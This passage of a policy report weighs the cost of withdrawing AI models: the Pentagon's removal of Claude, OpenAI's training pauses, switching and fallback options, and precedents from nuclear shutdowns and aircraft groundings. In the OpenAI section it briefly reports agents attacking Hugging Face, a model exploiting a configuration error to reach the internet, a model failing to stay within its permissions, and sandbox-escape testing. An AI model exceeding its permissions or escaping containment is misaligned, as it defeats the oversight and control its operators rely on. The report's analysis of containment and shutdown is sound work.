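
His solution was to buy several models, which makes the Pentagon less dependent on any one developer but just as dependent on AI. One official told Vincent that staff are not allowed to bring work into the office unless they have run it through AI at least once. If such habits spread, the military could find it harder to do without AI altogether, even if it can drop a single supplier more easily next time.

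### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI's pause differed from both of these cases because the company stopped its own work. It had already done so on a smaller scale in the summer. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped some uses of its frontier models on its research computers. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold longer, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*.

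OpenAI said that its stricter security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but customers kept their service. The technology site tbreak noted that the August pause covered training, so OpenAI's servers in the United Arab Emirates kept answering customers' requests. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge called OpenAI's announcement "the case for safety by press release" and questioned whether voluntary measures work without government oversight. The analyst Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the announcement but said that the details and follow-through would matter.

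In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and then paused training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. A model uses tools when it does something beyond writing an answer, such as running a program or searching the web.

OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had ended the pause and restarted training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as having also resumed "internal inference" 11 days after the pause began. That wording suggests the pause affected OpenAI's own researchers rather than the public. Neither newspaper reported that customers had lost anything, and users would surely have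 noticed if OpenAI had switched off web search in ChatGPT for 11 days.

In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests. Businesses hoping to use it would have to keep their present model for longer, but no existing service would stop.

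OpenAI used the 11 days to test its defences by having teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company then repaired. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which had found several weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, said they had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

OpenAI paused training even though its rivals could continue. But it lost less than two weeks, and apparently no sales. Withdrawing a model that customers were paying for would be a harder test of what a developer will give up voluntarily.

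### Comparing the three withdrawals

| | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Claude at the Pentagon | OpenAI's most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Commerce Department | The president and the defense secretary | OpenAI |
| What stopped | Two models, for all customers | All of one developer's models, for one very large customer and its military contractors | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference; one planned release |
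| Time from decision to stop | Under five hours | About eight months | Days at most |
| What stayed on | Anthropic's other models | Claude until its replacement was ready; Claude for commercial customers | Apparently everything that customers already used |
| Cost | Probably small | Slower work, recertification and rebuilt software | Delayed research and a shelved model |
| Who objected | Anthropic | Anthropic, military users, politicians and policy experts | Critics of the August pause wanted outside oversight |
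| How it ended | The department lifted the order after 18 days | Removal complete; Anthropic is still challenging it in court | Training resumed after 11 days |

Withdrawing Fable 5 took five hours, while withdrawing Claude from the Pentagon took eight months, roughly the time needed to find, approve and connect a replacement. Anthropic ran Fable 5 for its customers and could stop answering their requests. The Pentagon's version of Claude was on classified networks, and in court the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment. Anthropic therefore probably could not turn it off remotely, and the military had to remove it itself. The military could have cut off access much sooner if it had been willing to do without the work Claude did.

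Some of that time was specific to the military. A bank does not need clearance to put a new model on a classified network, though it may have to satisfy its own regulators. But many businesses have neither the Pentagon's budget nor its power to make suppliers hurry. The eight months are therefore an example of how integration slows a withdrawal, but other organisations may need more or less time.

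Losing a long-established model without notice would probably do the most harm, and neither US order caused that. Fable 5 was only three days old when it was abruptly withdrawn, and the Pentagon, which relied heavily on Claude, had months to prepare. If Anthropic had also been forced to stop serving Opus 4.8 on the evening of 12 June, far more customers would have lost a model they depended on for their daily work.

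Other frontier models also stayed available throughout. Fable 5's users could switch to Opus 4.8, and the Pentagon could switch to models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. If Trump's order had covered every frontier model, the military would have had to rely on older software and its own staff, more of whom would have had to search through data in Excel.

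## Switching to another or older model

Fable 5's customers could go back to Opus 4.8 by changing one name in their software. Switching can take longer, as it did at the Pentagon, depending mostly on what an organisation has built around its model and who has to approve a new one.

### What a firm has to change

Each request from the bank's assistant names the model that should answer it. If the replacement comes from the same developer, a programmer can change the name in minutes. Switching to a rival's model requires a new account and a slightly different message format. Even a newer model from the same developer can reject old settings. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company's recent models return an error if a customer changes the "temperature", which controls how much the answers vary.

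The software company may need to reword the prompt, the instructions its software adds to every question, because models react differently to the same text. If the assistant can look up an account balance, the company also has to describe that tool to the new model and check that the model uses it correctly.

A fine-tuned model is harder to replace, because the extra training changed only the old model's weights. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions along with their base model. From 6 January 2027, even existing customers will not be able to start new fine-tuning on its self-service platform. Customers who lose a fine-tuned model after that would have to train another company's model or try to get the same results with a longer prompt.

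The bank then has to test the new model, approve its security, agree a contract and give its staff time to learn where the model makes mistakes. The times below are rough estimates for that kind of company, and some of the steps can overlap.

| What changes | Another model from the same developer | A rival's model |
|---|---|---|
| Interface call | Minutes | Hours to days |
| Prompts and tool definitions | Hours to days | Days to weeks |
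| Fine-tuned version | Weeks | Weeks to months |
| Tests | Days | Weeks |
| Security approval | Days | Weeks to months |
| Contract | Usually nothing | Days if the bank's cloud provider already sells the model, otherwise weeks to months |
| Staff habits | Days | Weeks |

Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, measured the programming part of this work by searching GitHub for changes that programmers made after OpenAI, Anthropic or Google announced a model's retirement. Programs that only sent prompts typically needed six new lines of code. Agents needed 63, programs that search a collection of documents needed 155, and programs built on a fine-tuned model needed 693. Only 8% of the changes that named a new model moved to a different developer, so these figures mostly describe switches between models from the same developer, which are easier.

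In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe a model switch at their employer Verint, which sells customer-service software. Verint had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. It considered only models that had passed its checks on privacy, bias, licensing and cost and were available in every region where it had customers. It ruled out two OpenAI models because they could not reliably produce the format its software reads. A model from Alibaba's Qwen family had the same problem until the team added examples to the prompt.

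Verint chose that Qwen model for most of the work and an Amazon model for questions that involve files. Both answered more test questions correctly than Claude 3 Haiku had. The old prompt worked well with the new models, and rewriting it, by hand or with automatic tools, did not clearly improve it.

Switching models gets faster with practice. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the software company Tursio took a couple of months to switch models the first time, but only a couple of weeks once it had a set of tests and a routine for using them.

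Kim estimates that 82% of the changes came after the old model's shutdown date. Of these late changes, 27% came within a month and 55% within three months. The 30-day wait assumed earlier for the CrowdStrike comparison would therefore be optimistic for these projects, though a bank whose customers were complaining would presumably switch faster than a volunteer. Many of the programs may also have had no users at the time, since only 40% of the late changes repaired something that had broken.

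Longer notice helped a lot. Programmers made 89% of the changes late when Anthropic retired a model with two to four months' notice, but only 13% when OpenAI gave a year's notice for one of its services.

Some of the failures were hard to spot. One program for identifying dog breeds labeled every dog a golden retriever after its model disappeared, because its code returned that answer whenever it hit an error. A firm that loses a model may therefore keep giving customers wrong answers for weeks.

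### Automatic routing

A company can prepare for the loss of a model by installing a router, a program that sits between its own software and the models. The router sends each request to the first model on a list ranked by preference. If it receives an error, or no answer within perhaps ten seconds, it converts the request to the format used by a second developer's model and sends it there. After several failures in a row, it skips the first model for a few minutes so that customers do not have to wait. Customers might notice only that one reply was slow.

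The slow steps in the table still have to happen beforehand. The second model needs a contract, a security approval, a tested prompt and a high enough request limit. Switching an agent takes more care, because the second model has to know what the first has already done. If an agent loses its model just after making a payment, the second model might make the payment again.

Kim found that only 3% of the changes were made where a router or something similar was already in place, and 70% of those changes still came after the shutdown date. Some of these routers may have listed only one developer's models, or had no second model.

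Firms that buy AI inside another product may have to wait for the seller to switch models or do it themselves. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned customers of its automation service that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date. Each customer had to find the affected steps and choose another model.

### How well prompts and agents carry over

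Moving a prompt to another model usually does little harm. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested prompts tuned for one model on other models, which had to judge whether one statement follows from another. Their accuracy was on average 1.4% lower than without the transferred prompts. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), transferred prompts for solving chess puzzles helped in 31 of 49 pairings and hurt in 16. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) reports that prompts tuned for a DeepSeek model usually helped two other models too, though less, and that a few did worse than the untuned prompt.

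A prompt written for one model can also fail completely on another. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut prompts down to the least that one model needed. Most of the shortened prompts also worked on other models, but one made for a Qwen model failed on all of them. AI developers charge by the length of the text, so companies have a reason to trim their prompts, which could make their fallback model perform worse without their noticing.

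*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) measured how often agents still followed their instructions after a test put them under pressure. All three models tested did so between 94% and 97% of the time. Swapping one model for another changed the rate by 3.3 percentage points in one pairing and 2.5 in another, with no significant change in the third. If the bank's assistant answers 10,000 questions a day, a 3.3-point fall could mean 330 more replies a day that break a rule.

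A small average change can also hide larger changes in both directions on individual questions. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked three OpenAI models 900 test questions, 50 times each, changing only the model's name. They counted a result as reliably better or worse only if the share of correct answers moved by at least 20 points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol, released four months after GPT-5.4, scored 3.2 points higher on average on hard mathematics but did reliably worse on 5% of the problems.

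The same results show what would change if a company returned from Sol to GPT-5.4. The older model scored lower on knowledge and mathematics, by under four points in each, but two points higher on a test of following instructions. On that test, going back would make the answers reliably better for 13% of prompts and reliably worse for 11%. A four-month-old fallback therefore has somewhat different faults, and the bank can only find them by testing the model on its own customers' questions.

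Many of these faults concern format. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 on following instructions under strict marking, but only 0.04 points lower when the marker ignored small differences in layout. A person would hardly notice these differences, but a program that expects an exact format might reject the reply, as Verint found with the two OpenAI models.

### Falling back six or twelve months

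The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many standard tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Switching from the best current model to the best model of six months earlier therefore lowers the score by about 7 points, and switching to the best model of a year earlier lowers it by about 14.

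Actual models fit this fairly well. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162.5. The best model from six months earlier, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 155.1, and the best from a year earlier, o3-pro, scored 147.5. Switching to a year-old model also means losing more capability than it used to, because scores on the index rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI.

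These points do not convert into money or hours of work. A firm loses most on tasks that only the newest models can do, and perhaps nothing on the rest. That second group can be large. Verint, for example, considered its chat system's answers good enough for business with Claude 3 Haiku, a March 2024 model that scores 117.5, 45 points below Fable 5. A programmer who leaves an agent to work alone for hours would feel the loss of even a few months' progress much more.

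Open-weight models are the most durable fallback, because nobody can recall the copies. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. That estimate counts an open model as having caught up even when it scores lower, if the difference could be due to chance. Requiring a strictly higher score raises the lag to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

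Epoch also says the true gap may be wider, since the leading companies do not always release their best models and open models tend to do worse on private tests, probably because their developers concentrate on the public ones. The gap is larger for some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in April that the three best open models scored 34% to 36% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, while GPT-5.5 scored 44%.

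The analysts Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) were more optimistic by August. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, they judged that two newer Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. If they are right, much of that work could continue even if every closed model became unavailable, provided somebody has enough chips to run the open ones.

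### Spare capacity

A rival's model can take over only if the rival has spare servers. In a hypothetical market, developer A handles 40% of all requests, B 30%, C 20% and smaller suppliers 10%. Every request needs the same amount of computing, and at the busiest hour each supplier uses 80% of its servers.

At that hour B, C and the smaller suppliers handle 60 requests out of every 100 and could handle 75. If a government shuts down A, its customers send them another 40 requests, but they have room for only 15. The other 25 have to wait or go unanswered. If the remaining suppliers were already using 90% of their servers to handle the original 60, they would have room for fewer than seven more.

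Postponing work would help, because if a quarter of everyone's requests could wait until night, the rest would just fit within the available capacity. Reports and routine code checks can often wait, but a bank's customers want an immediate answer. Suppliers could encourage postponement by charging more at busy times, or they could serve existing customers first and turn new ones away.

If the government withdraws only one of A's models, A can load an older model onto the same servers and still answer every request, as long as the older model needs no more computing than the withdrawn one. Shutting down A, B and C together would leave 90 of every 100 requests to the smaller suppliers, which have room for only 2.5.

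However, A's servers would still exist. If A rents them from a cloud company, that company could rent them to B instead, or run open-weight models on them. The speed of this switch would depend on the contracts and on whether the other model's software works with the same chips. A government that wanted to limit the harm could include reuse of the servers in the order.

The 80% in the example is a guess, but there is some evidence that capacity is tight. Anthropic says it retires old models to make room for new ones. A company with many idle servers would have less reason to do that.

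Buying from two developers also gives less protection than it seems to if both models run in the same cloud. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer Claude, so if a bank uses Claude and one of Google's own models through Google Cloud, cutting off that cloud would stop both.

### How long old models stay available

An older model is often the easiest fallback, but developers do not keep old models running indefinitely. They retire them to free servers and to have fewer models to maintain. In an email reproduced in *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI said that retirements would improve reliability and make it simpler to choose a model.

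Companies differ in how much notice they give customers before retiring a model. OpenAI promises at least six months for its main models, three for specialised versions and sometimes only two weeks for previews. Anthropic promises at least 60 days. Google publishes the earliest date on which it might retire a model and, according to Kim, gives at least two weeks for previews. Some cloud companies set their own schedules. DigitalOcean emails customers 14 days before it retires a model, although it may follow the developer's dates for models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

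Anthropic has deprecated most of its models about a year after release. It still runs deprecated models but has announced or is planning their retirement. In early December 2026, customers could use only one of its large Opus models that was more than a year old, Opus 4.5, which was due to be retired in January. The oldest Opus model without a fixed retirement date was Opus 4.6, released in February. OpenAI keeps its main models somewhat longer. For example, it scheduled GPT-5's shutdown for 11 December 2026, 16 months after its release.

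The public can lose access to an old model before companies do. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, four months after releasing it, but planned to keep offering it to software developers until April 2027.

Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models and hopes to make them available again one day. OpenAI sometimes lets customers keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated servers. In an emergency, either company could presumably bring a retired model back, but it would need servers to run the model, and its customers would have to switch again.

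None of these notice periods protects customers from an emergency shutdown. OpenAI's policy makes an exception for safety and legal compliance, and the US government gave Anthropic a few hours to withdraw Fable 5.

### A replacement with the same fault

Switching to a rival's model reduces the harm of a shutdown, but it may also bring back the danger that prompted the shutdown. Anthropic claimed that GPT-5.5 had the same ability that had alarmed the government about Fable 5. If so, customers who switched to GPT-5.5 kept that ability.

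Switching models is more likely to remove a fault caused by a mistake in one company's training run than a danger that comes from skill, such as being very good at breaking into computers. Any equally skilled model is likely to share that danger, so the better a replacement is at the original's work, the more likely it is to be dangerous in the same way. An older or weaker model would be safer in that respect but would do less of the work, and it may also have weaker safeguards.

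Suppose all the customers move to a rival model that has a 50% chance of having the same fault. The shutdown then has at most a 50% chance of removing the danger, which doubles the threshold for ordering it. Officials could reduce this uncertainty by testing the rival for the fault before recommending it. That might take hours or days if they know how to produce the fault, but if they know only that the first model behaved strangely, they may not know what to look for.

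Open-weight models limit how long a shutdown can keep dangerous skills from spreading. If they stay six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity, and a government withdraws a closed model in January because of a dangerous ability, freely available models will have that ability by about August. The shutdown could still be worthwhile, because defenders would have those months to repair their software.

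### How fallbacks shrink as a shutdown widens

The next table shows what each of the four scopes would have left available on 12 June 2026, the day of the Fable 5 order. The scores come from Epoch AI, and the last column assumes progress of 14 points a year. The row for all frontier models assumes that companies could keep running open-weight models.

| Scope of shutdown | Likely fallback | Score | Points below Fable 5 | Months of progress lost |
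|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model (Fable 5) | Claude Opus 4.8, from the same developer | 157.7 | 4.8 | 4 |
| One developer's models (Anthropic's) | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 | Less than 1 |
| All frontier models | Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model | 151.0 | 11.5 | 10 |
| All large-scale AI computing | Gemma 4 31B, a small open-weight model, on the firm's own machine | 142.4 | 20.1 | 17 |

Customers who lost all of Anthropic's models would have lost less capability than those who went back to Opus 4.8, because they could have moved to an OpenAI model that was almost as good as Fable 5. But changing developers would have taken longer, and they would have had to compete for OpenAI's spare servers. Customers who lost only Fable 5 could choose between switching quickly to the slightly weaker Opus 4.8 and switching more slowly to OpenAI's model.

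Other companies do not always have a model close to the best one. No model since GPT-4 has led the index for much longer than three months, according to Epoch AI, but the next leader often comes from the same company. OpenAI's models held first place from December 2025 until Fable 5 appeared. If a government had shut down all of OpenAI's models in late April 2026, the best replacement would have been Claude Opus 4.7, which scored nearly 6 points lower and was about five months behind.

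The third row also depends on the month. Five weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot announced the open-weight Kimi K3, which scores 157.3 and reduced the gap from 11.5 points to about 5. An order covering only American frontier models would also leave closed Chinese models available. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months.

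Kimi K3 would be little use if all large-scale computing stopped. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Even at only half a byte per parameter, it needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, almost 90 times as much as a laptop with 16 gigabytes has. Gemma 4 31B needs about 16 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter, so it could run on a good office workstation.

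Gemma 4 31B scores about the same as OpenAI's o1, the best model of December 2024, and 25 points higher than Claude 3 Haiku, which had been good enough for Verint's customers. Even after the widest shutdown, firms might therefore still have a model capable of answering simple questions, but they would be short of machines to run it. Verint's system handles about two chats a second on average, and more at busy times. One workstation could not keep up, and a company that had always rented its computing would be trying to buy servers at the same time as everyone else.

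## Costly shutdowns that societies accepted

A company that had to run a small model on an office workstation would lose a lot, but people have accepted large losses before when they thought something was too dangerous to keep running. For example, Japan got over 30% of its electricity from nuclear power at the start of 2011 and none by May 2012.

### Japan's reactors after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Japan had 54 reactors, 37 of them running at the time. The last one stopped on 5 May 2012, although nobody had ordered them all to shut down. Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked the owner of the Hamaoka plant, which is in an area prone to earthquakes, to close it, and the company agreed even though he had no legal power to force it. Most of the other reactors ran until their next routine inspection, which Japanese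 law required about every 13 months. They then stayed off because the government wanted new safety tests and local politicians were reluctant to approve a restart.

Japan's nuclear shutdown was easier because a reactor that had stopped for inspection stayed off until somebody took responsibility for restarting it. A dangerous AI model, by contrast, keeps running if officials do nothing.

To replace the reactors, power companies imported more fuel and started up old coal, gas and oil plants, many of which had been idle. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) reports that the share of electricity from fossil fuels rose from 62% to 88% in four years. Japan was fortunate that the old plants still existed. AI companies retire their old models, so they may not have a similar reserve.

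Japan also had to use less electricity. The Tokyo region had rolling blackouts right after the earthquake. In the summer of 2011, the government required large users there and in the north-east to cut their peak consumption by 15%, according to *Dynamic linear modeling of monthly electricity demand in Japan*. Other companies and households saved electricity voluntarily, for example by using less air conditioning.

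Japan's economy ministry estimated that replacing nuclear power cost ¥3.1 trillion a year between 2011 and 2014. This was about $34 billion, or 0.65% of GDP, equal to 2.4 days of Japan's output. By comparison, the CrowdStrike outage cost the largest American companies about 7% of one day's US output.

Over four years, the cost to Japan added up to 2.6% of one year's output. The highest earlier estimate for an AI shutdown, $324 billion, is about 1.1% of annual US output. Japan therefore accepted a larger loss relative to its economy, but over years rather than the 90 days assumed in the AI estimate. A sudden loss would probably meet more resistance than a slow one of the same size.

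Household electricity prices rose everywhere, but by different amounts.

| Region | Share of electricity from nuclear power before 2011 | Rise in household price, January 2011 to December 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Hokkaido | 44% | 33% |
| Kansai | 44% | 29% |
| Tokyo | 28% | 38% |
| Chugoku | 3% | 15% |
| Okinawa | 0% | 14% |

Prices also rose in Okinawa, which had no reactors, so the shutdown cannot explain the whole increase. Oil also became more expensive in those years. The increase also depended on the replacement fuel. Shikoku relied on nuclear power about as much as Hokkaido did, but its prices rose less because it switched mostly to cheap coal, while Hokkaido burned more oil.

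### Deaths from expensive electricity

Neidell and colleagues examined how these prices affected deaths in Japan's 21 largest cities from 2007 to 2014. They found that a 10% price rise reduced household electricity use by about 3%, after a delay of up to two months, because people learn the new price from their bills. Most Japanese homes use electricity for heating, so people who economised in winter were colder. Each hour below freezing raised the death rate, mainly from heart disease and strokes, and the increase was larger when electricity was expensive.

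Neidell and colleagues estimate that temperatures below freezing caused 1,683 deaths a year in these cities between 2011 and 2014, and that 320 of those deaths each year, or 1,280 over the four years, would not have happened if prices had not risen. The cities contain 28% of Japan's population, and they calculate that the national total would be over 4,500 if the rest of the country had similar weather and reacted the same way.

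The estimate attributes the whole price rise to the shutdown, which probably makes it too high, given what happened in Okinawa. But it leaves out deaths caused by air pollution from burning more coal, oil and gas.

Neidell and colleagues concluded that stopping nuclear power had killed more people than the Fukushima accident. For the accident, they cited an estimate of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projection of 130 from radiation. But judging whether the shutdown was a mistake requires comparing the deaths it caused with the deaths it prevented, which depend on how likely a second accident was. Closing the other reactors could not have saved anyone from an accident that had already happened. The revised version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021), still finds that higher electricity prices increased deaths, but its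 abstract no longer compares those deaths with the accident's.

The 2019 paper also points out that these deaths went largely unnoticed, because nobody can tell which people would have survived with cheaper heating. The deaths therefore put little pressure on politicians to restart the reactors.

### Turning the reactors back on

Japan did restart two reactors early, at the Ohi plant in July 2012, because the government feared summer power shortages in Kansai, one of the regions that had relied most on nuclear power. They were the only two of the country's 54 reactors running that August, according to *China and the Global Uranium Market*. They stopped again in September 2013, and Japan then had no nuclear power until August 2015.

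Kansai's heavy dependence on nuclear power made an early restart possible there. Hokkaido had relied on nuclear power just as much, and its electricity prices rose even more, but its governor did not approve a reactor restart until December 2025.

By 2026, Japan had restarted 15 reactors (*Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026)), out of 33 that could still operate. They produced 101 terawatt-hours in 2025 (Power Technology, *Japan's nuclear restarts hit waste management and licensing hurdles, says GlobalData* (2026)), about a third of what Japan's reactors produced in 2010.

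The fifteenth reactor to restart was at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant. It started on 21 January 2026 after nearly 14 years offline. Its owner had spent almost ¥1.2 trillion on safety improvements at the plant, according to CNA's *Japan restarts operations at world’s largest nuclear plant*. Two alarms then delayed commercial operation until 16 April (The Straits Times' *Commercial operation begins at TEPCO’s recently rebooted nuclear plant in Japan*). The plant's superintendent told CNA that half the reactor's workers had never worked at an operating plant. An AI developer could restart a stored model much faster, but after several years it might also have few engineers who remembered how to run the model.

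Japan's 2025 energy plan dropped the goal of reducing dependence on nuclear power and aims for it to supply 20% of electricity by fiscal 2040, up from less than 10%, according to The Japan News' *Restarted Reactor Key Milestone in Japan Energy Policy* (2026). The world's largest nuclear plant reopened during a global oil crisis, according to Yamaguchi's *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (2026). Japan had tolerated relying on imported fuel as a fallback for years, but this became less attractive when the fuel was scarce.

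### Germany's phase-out

Germany began closing its reactors days after the Fukushima meltdowns in Japan, without having had an accident of its own. Chancellor Angela Merkel's government and the German states told the operators of the seven oldest reactors to stop them for three months. An eighth was already off. That summer parliament made all eight closures permanent and set closing dates for the other nine reactors. The last three closed in April 2023, a few months late because Germany had lost its Russian gas.

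*The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2022) estimates what the 2011 reactor closures cost. The three economists trained a model on hourly data to predict how much electricity each German power plant would produce from demand, fuel prices and renewable energy supply. They then used it to simulate a Germany in which the reactors had stayed open.

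Winters estimates in *The Unintended Consequences* that Germany's reactors produced 53 terawatt-hours less in 2017 than they would have without the nuclear phase-out. Extra coal power made up about 65% of the shortfall, lower exports 19% and gas 15%. Wholesale electricity prices were only 4% higher, but air pollution from power plants caused about 1,140 more deaths.

The working paper put the total cost of Germany's nuclear phaseout at $12.2 billion a year, including $8.7 billion for air pollution, according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. The published version lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. The total depends heavily on the dollar value assigned to each death. The working paper's figures imply almost $8 million per death, and halving that value would lower the total by about $4 billion a year.

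Jarvis argues that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the danger of an accident to think the closures worthwhile. A rough calculation supports this. If a major accident would cost €500 billion, closing the eight reactors would be worth €3 billion a year only if it prevented a 0.6% annual chance of one. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for a total of about 14,500 years and had two accidents that released large amounts of radiation. At that rate, eight reactors would have about a 0.1% chance of such an accident each year. German reactors may have been safer than average, which would further weaken the case for closing them, but a more expensive accident would strengthen it.

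The main dispute is about what Germany would have built if it had kept its reactors. Winters assumes the same amount of renewable energy with and without the phase-out. Ramana and Delumeau (2020) trace the growth of renewables to the law that first planned the phase-out. Wind, solar and biomass rose from 19 terawatt-hours in 2002 to 203 in 2018, while nuclear power fell from 165 to 76. If the phase-out caused much of that growth, keeping more reactors would also have meant fewer wind turbines, and would have avoided less coal burning than the estimates suggest.

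Deschenes (2022) responds in *Out of phase* that he and his co-authors allowed for faster investment in renewables and still found that coal and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. Germany could also have subsidised wind and solar power without closing reactors. Its total coal use did fall, as defenders of the phase-out emphasise, but it might have fallen faster with the reactors open.

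In *Nuclear turn*, Kendziorski, Kemfert and colleagues (2021) judged that Germany could close its last six reactors and still have enough generating capacity. This addresses concerns about blackouts but not about pollution.

Estimates of the total deaths vary widely. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* puts them at 5,800, while the campaign group WePlanet says 19,200. WePlanet assumes that coal replaced 98% of the lost electricity, a much larger share than in Winters's comparison.

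The phase-out remained popular despite these costs. Deschenes cites a 2015 survey in which 81% of Germans supported it. He suggests that people can easily picture a nuclear accident but can't tell which deaths a particular coal plant caused.

### Lockdowns

The lockdowns of 2020 stopped far more of the economy than either set of reactor closures. Between the first and second quarters of that year, output fell by about 8% in the United States and about a fifth in Britain. But government orders caused only part of this fall, because many people stayed home voluntarily.

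Goolsbee and Syverson, in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, tried to separate the two causes using mobile phone data on visits to 2.25 million American businesses between 1 March and 16 May 2020. They compared similar shops a few miles apart, one under a shutdown order and the other not, which was possible because neighbouring counties often imposed restrictions at different times. Visits fell by 60 percentage points overall, but the orders explained only 7 of those points.

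Several details support their conclusion that fear caused most of the drop in visits. Visits started falling before the orders, fell more where more people were dying, and shifted from crowded shops to quieter ones. When states lifted their orders, visits recovered only slightly. The orders did affect where people spent money, for example by moving customers from restaurants to grocery stores.

The comparison could understate the effect of the orders. A shutdown in one county might have frightened people in the next, and closing schools or factories could have reduced output without changing how often people shopped. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the orders caused exactly 7/60 of the fall in GDP.

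The finding affects estimates of the cost of an AI shutdown because the *C* in the earlier rule should include only losses that the order adds. If an AI system had just caused a disaster, some customers would stop using it without an order, and their losses would not count toward *C*. But voluntary withdrawal would probably be weaker than in 2020, because shoppers who stayed home protected themselves, while a bank that gives up a dangerous model gets little protection if its competitors keep it.

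Lockdowns are also the best example here of governments acting on a forecast. New Zealand imposed its strictest lockdown on 25 March 2020, four days before its first death from Covid-19. But its government could see what was happening in Italy, so it did not have to rely on theory alone.

### Grounded aircraft

On 11 September 2001, after hijackers had flown airliners into the World Trade Center, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, ordered every civilian aircraft over the country to land. Ben Sliney gave the order on his first day as the FAA's national operations manager. About 4,500 aircraft landed within a few hours, and airlines resumed limited flights two days later.

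The airlines said they lost more than $300 million a day during the grounding. Within two weeks Congress gave them $5 billion in compensation and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees, which also covered later losses. Passenger numbers took almost three years to recover because many people were afraid to fly or had less reason to travel, so the grounding caused only part of the industry's losses.

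The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is closer to the withdrawal of a single AI model. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that relied on a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and other countries soon followed. The FAA at first said it had no basis for grounding it, but did so two days later, when satellite data and evidence from the crash site suggested that the two accidents were similar.

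The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX covered nearly 400 aircraft and lasted 20 months in the United States and longer in China. It cost Boeing about $20 billion, including compensation to airlines. Airlines cancelled flights and kept older aircraft in service, but passengers could still fly because the MAX was only a small part of the world's fleet.

The delay in grounding the MAX after its first crash gives some support to the weak claim. An internal FAA analysis had estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The cost of grounding an important new aircraft may have contributed to that decision, but so may the mistaken belief that pilots could handle the fault.

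### Six points of comparison

| | Japan's reactors | Germany's reactors | Lockdowns | US flights, 2001 | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | A meltdown at home | A meltdown in Japan | Deaths at home or abroad | Attacks that killed thousands | Two crashes |
| Agreement on its cause | On the accident, but not on the danger of other reactors | On the accident, but not on the danger in Germany | Broad | Immediate | Partial until the second crash |
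| Working fallback | Old power plants and saving electricity | Coal, gas and lower exports | Remote work and deliveries, for some | Cars, trains and phone calls | Other aircraft |
| Who paid | Customers and power companies | Mostly people exposed to pollution | Workers, businesses and taxpayers | Airlines, passengers and taxpayers | Mostly Boeing, along with airlines |
| Meant to be temporary? | Yes | At first | Yes | Yes | Yes, until Boeing repaired it |
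| Who had the power to order it | Nobody clearly had power over all of them, but officials could block restarts | The government and parliament | National and local governments | The FAA | Each country's aviation authority |

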